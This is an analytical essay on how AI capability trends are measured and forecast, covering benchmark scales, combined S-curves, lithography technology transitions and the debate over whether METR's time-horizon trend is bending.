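Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, steady when measured in doublings, and slowing when measured in failures per hour, which can never fall below zero. All three measures contain the same information. Finding the curve's true shape would require a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of ability, as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. There are good reasons to doubt that any existing measure of AI capability works this way.

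Test percentages are a poor guide to the shape of the curve because they flatten near 0% and 100%. The ECI looks better, but the distances between its scores depend on its formula. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This follows from its assumption that the same logistic curve, shifted and stretched, links ability to scores on every benchmark. With a different S-shaped curve, the models could keep the same order but have different distances between them.

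Each additional hour of task length probably doesn't represent an equal gain in ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes in early 2025, which is less than 4% of the 27 hours that the best public models reached in November 2026. If ability were proportional to hours, more than 96% of all progress in AI would have happened in less than two years. The growth may look exponential partly because a slightly harder problem can take a person several times as long. If the difficulty of the problems a model can solve rose at a steady rate, the human hours would then grow exponentially. Pretraining loss also has exact units, but they measure prediction error rather than ability.

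Tests also change along with the models, because their designers want questions that the current best models get partly right. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, and the fitting method doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will look like an acceleration. This could explain the bend in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and test designers published many new reasoning tests. METR's data also show signs of a faster trend from 2024, but they may not be independent confirmation. Kwa and colleagues saw success rates in METR's suite jump at the boundary between the tasks of under a minute, which they wrote specially, and the longer tasks, which came from other collections. If the longer tasks also separate models more sharply, both measures could be distorted in the same way. Nobody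 has shown that they do, and the data are just as compatible with a real acceleration.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. Stretching a scale doesn't change which of two models is ahead, or how many months one developer took to match another. If models stopped improving, the line would be flat whether it was plotted in hours, doublings or failures per hour. But a claim that progress is slowing but hasn't stopped can be true on one scale and false on another, and most claims about AI's position on an S-curve are of this kind.

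A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by predicting an outcome that matters in its own right. A company that wants to know when AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time needs a trend in task length that has been regular enough to extend, but it doesn't need to know how much ability a month represents. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and forecast a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Anyone can check such a forecast as the data come in. At a doubling every 212 days, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would have grown to about 8 hours by November 2026. The figure of 27 hours comes from newer and harder tasks, but it suggests that the forecast was too slow.

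People also have reason to prefer a scale that forecasts well. Ho and colleagues' index predicted time horizons better than GPQA Diamond, a science test that explained 75% of the variation. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median benchmark explained 62%. Extending the index's straight line from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived.

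This defence works only for the outcome the scale measures. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most office work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messier work, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. Each feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but success rates rose over time about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. The trend in success rates may therefore carry over to real work better than their level does. Even so, no task had more than 8 of the 16 features, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

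### When the hard tasks run out

Near the top of a test, gains in ability barely change the score, and ability also becomes harder to measure precisely. The standard error of the log odds is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the share answered correctly. For the 41 private Tier 4 problems, it rises from 0.31 at a score of 50% to 1.0 at 40 correct answers. If a model solved all 41, the test would set no upper limit on its ability, so the model could be slightly or vastly better than Astra.

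Faulty questions can create a plateau well below 100%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a 2026 review led to changes in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers, no model could have scored above 62% on the original version. Some of the errors were probably less serious, but part of the jump from 38% to 83% may be due to these changes. Without them, the next few models might have seemed to hit a limit in mathematics.

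A plateau can also come from testing the same models repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the easier Tiers 1–3. The share of problems that GPT-5 had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5. Counting problems solved by other models raised the share to 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that unlimited attempts by all of them would reach at most 70%. That estimate applied only to the models of October 2025, and eleven months later GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the harder Tier 4.

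The time horizon has a similar weakness. The longest tasks in METR's original suite took people around 30 hours. Once a model completes most of these, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate then depends on a handful of results or on extending the fitted curve past the longest task, so the error bars become very wide. If METR instead reported the horizon of every such model as "30 hours or more", the chart would go flat while the models kept improving.

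New, harder tests solve this only once models start to pass them. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%, because results near either end give little information. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most models have scored close to zero on them.

FrontierMath's new extension is currently in that position. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 mathematical conjectures, all unsolved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored zero.

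## How several curves combine into one trend

A chart of AI progress usually shows one line, even when several curves combine to produce it. How much a reader can infer about those curves from the line depends on how they combine. They may multiply each other, the lowest may hold back the rest, a new curve may take over as an old one flattens, or one curve may change another's growth.

### Curves that multiply

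The total use of a chatbot is the number of users times the average use per user. If each follows a logistic curve, the total is their product:

Y = y₁ · y₂

When quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add. On a logistic curve the proportional growth rate is r(1 − p), where p is the position, so the total grows at the rate:

g = r₁(1 − p₁) + r₂(1 − p₂)

Each further factor adds another term of the same form. Every term shrinks as its curve rises, so total proportional growth slows from the start but continues until all the curves are near their ceilings. Multiplying logistic curves therefore can't produce a rise in proportional growth, such as the one METR's data seem to show.

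Suppose that r is 0.8 per year for the number of users and 1.2 for use per user, and that an outsider who sees only total use finds it growing at 1.04 per year. Perhaps 90% of the eventual users have joined, but each uses the chatbot only 20% as much as they eventually will:

0.8 · (1 − 0.9) + 1.2 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 + 0.96 = 1.04

Or perhaps only 20% of the eventual users have joined, but use per user has reached two thirds of its ceiling:

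0.8 · (1 − 0.2) + 1.2 · (1 − 0.667) = 0.64 + 0.40 = 1.04

The chatbot's owner should look for new uses in one case and new customers in the other. Waiting for more data on the total doesn't help much, as the table shows. The table sets today's total use to 1.

| Years from now | Total use if 90% of users have joined | Total use if 20% of users have joined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.33 |
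| 2 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 4.96 | 5.43 |
| 4 | 5.35 | 6.42 |
| Ceiling | 5.56 | 7.50 |

For two years the totals stay within about 3% of each other. Past data would help a little more, because a year ago the total was growing at 1.27 in one case and 1.47 in the other. But the outsider would also have to estimate both values of r from the same record, which has the same problems as fitting a single curve, but with twice as many unknowns. Even with a perfect fit, the outsider couldn't tell which of the two curves belongs to the users, since the product is the same in either order. These problems affect any model that explains one series with two S-curves, including the two-sigmoid model of METR's time horizons by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, which the next section discusses.

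A count of users would distinguish the two cases, because over the next year the number of users would rise by 6% in the first and 79% in the second. Dividing total use by the number of users would then give the other curve, use per user. If the record of users goes back to the early years, it also shows how far along their curve they are. Growth of 0.08 per year, down from 0.8 at the start, means that p is 0.9.

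Nobody can count "model quality" or "tool quality" in this way, but researchers can hold one fixed. If the factor with r = 0.8 stopped improving, total growth would drop from 1.04 to 0.96 in the first case and to 0.40 in the second. A later section covers experiments that hold one factor fixed.

### When the scarcest input sets the level

Some inputs can't replace each other. A data centre needs both chips and electricity, and extra chips do nothing without the power to run them. If each input is expressed as the amount of work it could support, the total is the smallest of them:

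Y = min(y₁, y₂, …)

The total grows at the same rate as whichever curve is lowest at the time, even if another curve is growing more slowly. In the next table, a company doubles its chips every year while its power supply grows by 20%.

| Year | Work the chips could support | Work the power could support | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 360 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 432 | 400 |
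| 3 | 800 | 518 | 518 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 622 | 622 |

Growth falls from 100% to 20% per year within two years, although neither input has slowed. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve to the last column would probably find a ceiling not far above 622, but there is no ceiling. The analyst also could not have predicted the slowdown from the figures up to year 2, which show only that the company had enough power.

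Changing one input at a time shows whether inputs multiply or limit each other. If they multiply, 10% more of either input always raises the total by 10%. In this example, 10% more chips would raise the total by 10% in year 1 but not at all in year 3. Most real cases probably lie in between, because people find ways to use less of whatever is scarce.

### A new curve taking over from an old one

If a new technology takes off as the last one flattens, the total can be the sum of their curves:

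Y = K₁/(1 + e^(−r₁(t − t₁))) + K₂/(1 + e^(−r₂(t − t₂))) + …

Suppose each technology has ten times the ceiling of the one before, reaches its midpoint five years later and has r = 1. The total then grows tenfold every five years for as long as new technologies keep coming, even though each one levels off. Its growth rate averages 0.46 per year but swings between about 0.37 and 0.56. In each cycle, the rate falls by a third over two and a half years, much as it would on a single curve nearing its ceiling, and then recovers.

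A forecaster therefore learns little about the whole sequence from knowing that the current technology is at 90% of its ceiling. As with the air speed record, they also need to know whether a successor exists, how good it could become and who would fund it. The total so far contains almost none of this information.

Growth can also speed up when logistic curves succeed one another. The total grows faster whenever a new curve takes over, and its average pace rises if successors arrive sooner or bring larger improvements. When logistic curves are instead multiplied together, or the lowest one sets the trend, proportional growth can only fall.

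### Curves that change each other's growth

Up to this point each curve has kept its own growth rate and ceiling. In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote equations for animal populations that affect each other, such as wolves and deer. Pistorius and Utterback (1996), in *A Lotka-Volterra model for multi-mode technological interaction*, adapted them to technologies. For two technologies, Escobido (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Competition*, starts from Verhulst's equation and adds one term:

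dy₁/dt = r₁ · y₁ · (1 − y₁/K₁) + (c₁₂/K₁) · y₁ · y₂

The equation for y₂ is the same with the labels swapped. c₁₂ measures how strongly technology 2 affects technology 1, and it can be positive or negative. Dividing by y₁ gives the proportional growth rate, r₁(1 − p₁) + c₁₂ · y₂/K₁, so a positive c₁₂ speeds up growth. It also raises the ceiling from K₁ to K₁ + (c₁₂/r₁) · y₂.

Utterback and Pistorius (1997), in *Multi-mode interaction among technologies*, distinguish three relationships by the signs of these effects. The table shows the outcome of each in Escobido's example, where both technologies have r = 0.1 and K = 2, and each c is 0.05 or −0.05.

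| Relationship | Effect on growth | Final level of technology 1 | Final level of technology 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No effect | 2 | 2 |
| Pure competition | Each slows the other | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Predator and prey | 2 helps 1, and 1 slows 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Symbiosis | Each helps the other | 4 | 4 |

Symbiosis doubles both ceilings, and the result is very sensitive to the strength of the link, c. With c = 0.09, the final level is 20. Once c₁₂ · c₂₁ reaches r₁ · r₂, which happens here at c = 0.1, neither technology has a ceiling, although each would have one on its own.

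The data may not show such a link. If the two technologies in the symbiosis example start at the same level, each follows an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 4, just as an independent technology with that ceiling would. The difference would show only if one of them stalled. If technology 2 stopped at a level of 1, technology 1 would level off at 2.5 instead of 4.

The AI curves plausibly reinforce each other. Paying users finance chips, more chips make better models possible, and better models attract more users. AI can also speed up AI research (covered in a later section on forecasting models). If these links are strong, a ceiling fitted to one curve is valid only as long as the others keep growing as they have.

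Some historical evidence suggests that new technologies can help old ones. Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz (2018), in *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations*, describe the trade in ice cut from frozen ponds. When steam-powered machines began making ice year-round, demand for pond ice tripled because many more people started using ice for cooling. Electric refrigerators later reduced the whole delivered-ice trade to small niches.

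Utterback and colleagues also fitted the coupled equations to 50 years of sales of plywood and oriented strand board, a cheaper panel made from the wood of small trees. They estimated the coefficients separately for successive ten-year periods so that the relationship could change. The two products appeared to help each other until 1973, then strand board grew at plywood's expense until 1999, and after that each held back the other. Unlike wolves and deer, technologies can change roles in this way, and a model with fixed coefficients would miss it.

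The plywood result is weak evidence for a general pattern. It is a single case, and the sales data combine strand board with an older product called waferboard. Strand board was still experimental around 1980, so the early "symbiosis" must mostly involve waferboard. Utterback and colleagues also note that symbiosis seemed to return whenever construction picked up. Two products sold to the same builders will rise together in a housing boom even if neither affects the other, and this would appear in the equations as mutual help. AI data have the same weakness, because a surge of investment can raise chip sales, model quality and adoption at once.

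More curves make the behaviour harder to predict. In *A system dynamics approach to technology interaction*, three technologies coupled by these equations can shift from levelling off to rising and falling in cycles.

### New technologies that wait for complements

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied many generations of the equipment that prints circuits onto computer chips to learn why some better technologies take over within a few years while others take decades or fail. They distinguish a product's performance as developed, which depends on its parts and design, from its performance as used, which also depends on complements. Complements are the things a buyer has to combine with the product, such as charging stations for an electric car.

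According to Adner and Kapoor, the pace of a transition depends on how long the new technology has to wait for its complements and on how much the old technology can still improve. This gives four regimes:

- **Creative destruction:** the complements are ready and the old technology has little room to improve, so the new one takes over quickly, as inkjet printers did from dot-matrix printers.
- **Robust coexistence:** the complements are ready but the old technology keeps improving, so both sell for a long time, like hybrid and petrol cars.
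- **Resilience illusion:** the complements are missing and the old technology has little room to improve. It keeps its market only until the complements arrive and then loses it fast, as paper maps did to satellite navigation.
- **Robust resilience:** the complements are missing and the old technology keeps improving, which makes for the slowest transition.

In lithography, the printing process used in chipmaking, light passes through a patterned mask, and usually a lens, onto a silicon wafer covered with a light-sensitive coating called the resist. Equipment makers build the light source and lens into the machine, so the mask and resist are the complements. Adner and Kapoor studied all ten new generations of machines that reached the market between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer details than the generation it challenged, and customers always wanted finer details, so neither inferior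 performance nor changing tastes can easily explain why some generations spread slowly.

Adner and Kapoor measured the wait for complements by counting articles about mask and resist problems in the industry's leading trade journal, leaving out those published more than five years after a machine's launch. They rated the challenge as high for generations with more than the average of 4.6 articles. Their interviews with 32 industry experts led to the same ratings.

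They measured the old technology's room for improvement from the specifications of the machines that the major manufacturers sold. For each transition, they compared the best old-generation machine on sale when the new generation arrived with the best one sold afterwards. A standard formula in optics let them find the source of the improvement:

smallest printable detail = k₁ · λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes the lens, and k₁ depends mainly on the mask and resist. The factors multiply, as users and use per user do in the chatbot example, but in this case there is enough data to separate them. Each machine's specifications gave the smallest detail, the wavelength and the lens value, so Adner and Kapoor could calculate k₁.

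The outcome was the number of years from a generation's first sale until its annual market share exceeded that of the generation it challenged. The 2011 draft of the study gives these results:

| Regime | Transition | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Creative destruction | Contact to proximity | 2 |
| | Proximity to projection | 2 |
| | Projection to G-line | 5 |
| | DUV 193 to DUV 193 immersion | 4 |
| Robust coexistence | G-line to I-line | 7 |
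| Resilience illusion | Projection to E-beam | Never |
| | Projection to X-ray | Never |
| Robust resilience | I-line to DUV 248 | 11 |
| | DUV 248 to DUV 193 | 11 |
| | DUV 193 to DUV 157 | Never |

The names refer to the design of the machine or the light it uses. DUV 248, for example, uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres. It went on sale in 1988, but existing resists absorbed too little of that light to work properly. Conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, better masks had let I-line machines print details as small as 350 nanometres, down from 500, which made them stronger competitors to DUV 248.

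The order of the regimes matches the predictions, but there are only ten transitions, and one regime contains a single case. The resilience illusion has the weakest support. Adner and Kapoor expected E-beam or X-ray machines to take over the market once their complements were ready, but G-line machines displaced the projection generation before that happened. E-beam machines could also take ten hours to print one wafer, a drawback that no mask or resist could fix.

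The old technology's measured room for improvement is also partly a result of slow transitions, because engineers have more time and more reason to improve a generation that stays on the market for eleven years. Adner and Kapoor document this with DUV 248, whose limit the industry's official roadmap put at 250 nanometres in 1991. When its successor ran late, chipmakers and suppliers moved research money back to DUV 248, and it reached 130 nanometres in 2001. The study therefore can't cleanly separate the effects of long waits for complements from those of large improvements in old machines, because the two aren't independent causes.

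These rescues kept chips improving steadily despite the delays to new machines. Anyone looking only at the trend in chips would have missed both the delays and the switch back to older equipment. Specialists also had trouble predicting the delays. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that new machines usually took twice as long as the three to five years forecast in industry roadmaps, or never became mainstream.

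### What carries over to AI

Replacing one language model with another is very different from using AI to replace an existing way of working. A new model can usually run in the same harness and follow the same kinds of instructions as the old one, so little else has to change before people can use it. Similarly, DUV 193 immersion machines spread quickly because they could use the existing light sources, lenses, masks and resists with only minor changes.

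An agent meant to take over employees' work may also need access to company records, a reliable way to check its results, and rules about who is responsible for its mistakes. A better model doesn't automatically provide these. The model's time horizon could therefore keep doubling while the agent has little effect on the work, and that effect could then grow suddenly when the last obstacle disappears.

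The old way of working can improve in the meantime, partly thanks to AI. Adner and Kapoor found that research on lenses for DUV 157 also improved the DUV 193 machines that DUV 157 was meant to replace. Similarly, an AI assistant that makes employees faster gives their employer less reason to hand the whole job to an agent.

Complements can also help forecasters rule out early dates. Adner and Kapoor give the example of hydrogen cars, which need a network of fuel stations that would take decades to build. Hydrogen cars therefore can't replace petrol cars any sooner if engineers perfect the fuel cell in four years rather than eight. Similarly, if a hospital needs five years to put its records into a form that an agent can use, a forecast that the agent will be working with those records in two years is wrong, however fast models improve.

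The lithography timings themselves don't transfer to AI. Chipmakers were a small group of expert buyers who mostly wanted one thing, and the size of the smallest printable detail explained 88% of the variation in machine prices. AI users want many different things, which no single measure comes close to describing.

Models also improve much faster than lithography machines did. If a complement takes two years to build and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about a hundredfold before the complement is ready. By then, the models may need a different complement or none at all.

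Unlike a lithography machine, AI can help build some of its own complements. A coding model can write much of the software that connects it to a company's records, so better models may shorten the wait for better tools. AI will probably do less to speed up power stations and liability rules, because they depend on construction, permits and political decisions.

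## The dispute over whether the METR time-horizon trend is bending

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that its midpoint had already passed. New models soon exceeded their curve. Their broader point, that the data couldn't rule out a coming slowdown, has held up better.

### METR's exponential trend

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, they found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They fitted an exponential trend (a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons), which explained 98% of the variation among the leading models. Linear and hyperbolic fits were both much worse.

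METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, says that METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because early data can't show where a ceiling would be. A ceiling may still exist, though.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-tested 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times:

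| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth was faster in the later periods on both sets of tasks, which a single logistic curve can't reproduce. But the size of the speed-up depends on the tasks. The enlarged suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

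### The case for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models in METR's data that had been the best at their release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, and the curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but its midpoint was far in the future.

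Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for how progress could look exponential and still be close to levelling off. In their account, developers first improved base models by adding data and making the models larger, until the cost became prohibitive. Then came reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and the new technique kept the overall trend going. Their second model multiplies the two sources of progress:

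h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon, b is a logistic curve for base models, r is a logistic curve for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model that doesn't reason, the r term is zero. The researchers chose multiplication because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve.

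They support this with a theorem about a simpler case, the product of any number of equally steep logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. With three curves, the product's proportional growth rate starts at three times that of a single curve, then falls roughly steadily as the curves pass their midpoints one after another. When the last curve passes its midpoint, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple from there.

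The theorem shows that progress levels off if every source of it has a ceiling and no new source appears. It can't show that AI has run out of new sources, and Ge and colleagues write that their model assumes a plateau unless there are further breakthroughs. The simplified case, a plain product of logistic curves, also can't reproduce the acceleration in METR's data. The fitted model can because of the 1 inside the bracket, which keeps the bracket's value close to 1 while reasoning is weak. The bracket adds almost no growth until reasoning starts to improve rapidly, when growth jumps.

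Both midpoints are based on little data. Every model on the list released after October 2024 can reason at length, so the list contains no pure base models from the period when the base curve supposedly flattened. The midpoint of the reasoning curve was more than six months after the release of the newest model, so it has the same problems as any forecast made from the early part of a curve.

### What the errors can show

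Ge and colleagues compared five fits by their mean squared error. The table adds the square root, which gives the typical miss in minutes.

| Fit | What the fitting method matched | Mean squared error | Typical miss, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Horizons | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Passes and failures on tasks | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 |
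| Base and reasoning, both splines | Passes and failures on tasks | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Passes and failures on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 |

Splines are flexible curves made by joining polynomial pieces. The single logistic curve has by far the smallest error of the five, but it is also the only one the researchers chose by minimising this error.

The table shows how much the fitting method matters. If reasoning contributed nothing, the model with two exponentials would become a plain exponential, so its best fit should have an error no larger than METR's. Instead, its error is eight times as large. The model with two logistic curves could likewise match the single logistic curve, but its error is seven times as large. The errors therefore can't be used to rank the curve shapes, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

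All five errors are also in-sample, meaning they come from the same 15 models used for fitting. A logistic curve with an extremely high ceiling is practically an exponential, so if both are fitted by the same method, the logistic will fit past data at least as well even when growth is exponential. A fairer test would have been to fit the curves to the older models and predict the newest ones.

Fitting the curve to minutes instead of their logarithms also gives the newest models most of the influence on the fit. The next table illustrates this with a logistic curve that has the published midpoint, an assumed ceiling of 200 minutes and odds that grow by 1% per day. The horizons are METR's estimates from the original tasks.

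| Model | METR's horizon, minutes | Curve, minutes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 0.06 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 4.0 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 53 | 9 |
| o3 | 94 | 75 | 360 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 130 | 63 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 173 | 168 | 25 |

The curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than four seconds, about 90 times too short, but this error adds less than a tenth as much to the total as being 19 minutes off for o3. Data from before 2025 therefore have almost no effect on such a fit. If the curve were fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, an error of a factor of two would count equally for every model.

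Fitting the logarithms of the horizons also suits the uncertainty in the data better. METR's 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, so the second interval is about 42 times as wide in minutes. Least squares on minutes treats both horizons as equally precise, so the horizons with the largest errors influence the fit most.

The 15 models also leave out some recent ones. According to METR's log, it added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a few days before the preprint's date. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, while the curve in the table can never exceed 200. The curve stood at about 169 minutes when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so adding that one model would have made the table's total squared error about 29 times as large. A new fit that included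 it would have had to rise well above the old one.

Opus 4.5 alone wasn't enough to refute the S-curve, because METR (2026) gave its time horizon a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the lower end is well below 200 minutes. Still, the absence of Opus 4.5 shows how easily one model could have moved the estimated midpoint.

Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract states the same modest aim and also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. Their evidence supports that aim much better than it supports the claim in the title.

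A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports the claim of fragility. It fitted four kinds of growth to the results from the enlarged suite, and all four matched the data about equally well:

| Growth in ability | Average date for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Steady (exponential in hours) | September 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 |
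| Levelling off at a ceiling | Almost never reached |

This is the familiar problem of estimating a ceiling from early data, but it doesn't support a midpoint in June 2025. The power-law curve could have bent up or down, and when fitted to the data it bent upwards.

### The models that followed

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

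Even the lower end is too high for the single logistic curve. Among the 15 models, the longest horizon by June 2025 was o3's 94 minutes. A midpoint near that level implies a ceiling twice as high, a little over three hours. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay ranks this fit first in its hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids, ahead of the solar forecasts.

The figure of 12 hours is itself uncertain. The enlarged suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) showed how far other reasonable choices would change the result for Opus 4.6:

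| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a different curve for success rates | Falls by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Falls by about 30%, but possibly by anything from 0% to 60% |

A 60% cut would leave 4.8 hours, which is still above the implied ceiling. METR also found that better results on short tasks could lower the estimate. When it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them made the curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

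METR's seven-month trend was also too slow. It implied a horizon of about six hours by July 2026, half of what Opus 4.6 had reached in February. Ge and colleagues' model with base and reasoning curves gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's trend until about July. Ge and colleagues were right that the exponential forecast was fragile, but it failed because growth was faster than it predicted.

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The forecast allowed for some acceleration, but by early March Cotra considered it much too conservative.

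The tasks then became too easy to show whether the trend was bending. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend, but also with a larger one.

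In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. These results don't belong on the same trend line as the earlier 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, because the tasks changed and the earlier estimate is uncertain. Going from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would mean a doubling time of 7.7 months, which looks like a slowdown. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be 3.8 months.

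The new doubling time, about 110 days, doesn't show a further acceleration either. It falls between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days for models released from 2023 on and 89 days for models released from 2024 on.

These results refute the dates in Ge and colleagues' paper more clearly than the structure of its model. Growth didn't pass its midpoint in June 2025, and the two-curve model's predictions were far too low by February 2026. Moving the midpoint of its reasoning curve to 2027 or 2028 could make the model fit the data again. The idea that reasoning will eventually level off could therefore still be right, but the paper no longer gives a reliable estimate of when.

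### Whether the tasks exaggerate the trend

Models are weaker at work that needs judgment than at the automatically scored tasks behind METR's time horizons. For example, Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On an open-ended research task in METR's June tests, Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

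A low score on hard-to-score tasks at one date shows that models have further to go on them, but not whether progress is slowing. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on these tasks too.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index with the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

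That could mean progress on benchmarks increasingly overstates progress in real work. But Naam's comparison used projected time horizons rather than METR's measurements, and employees may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

Measuring task difficulty by how long tasks take humans may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

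The best models crossed that easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024, so the trend probably exaggerates progress in those years. The easy stretch can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because horizons were already longer than 30 minutes by then. If anything, leaving it should have made the trend appear to slow.

A bias in the other direction may make the measured growth too slow. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Stronger people would finish sooner, so those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and recent models' measured horizons would be too low. Only METR has the data to check this.

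### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) avoided the problem of in-sample errors by testing each curve's predictions on models not yet included in its fit. It used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

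They fitted all eight curves to the earliest few models on each measure and compared the predictions with later results. Then they added the next model and repeated the process. For the time horizon, the first round used models up to January 2024. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

One candidate was a straight line, which for the time horizon means exponential growth in hours. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could change slope once. The other five curved upwards, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date.

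Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and the pair of lines predicted them best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the current rate of growth remains uncertain.

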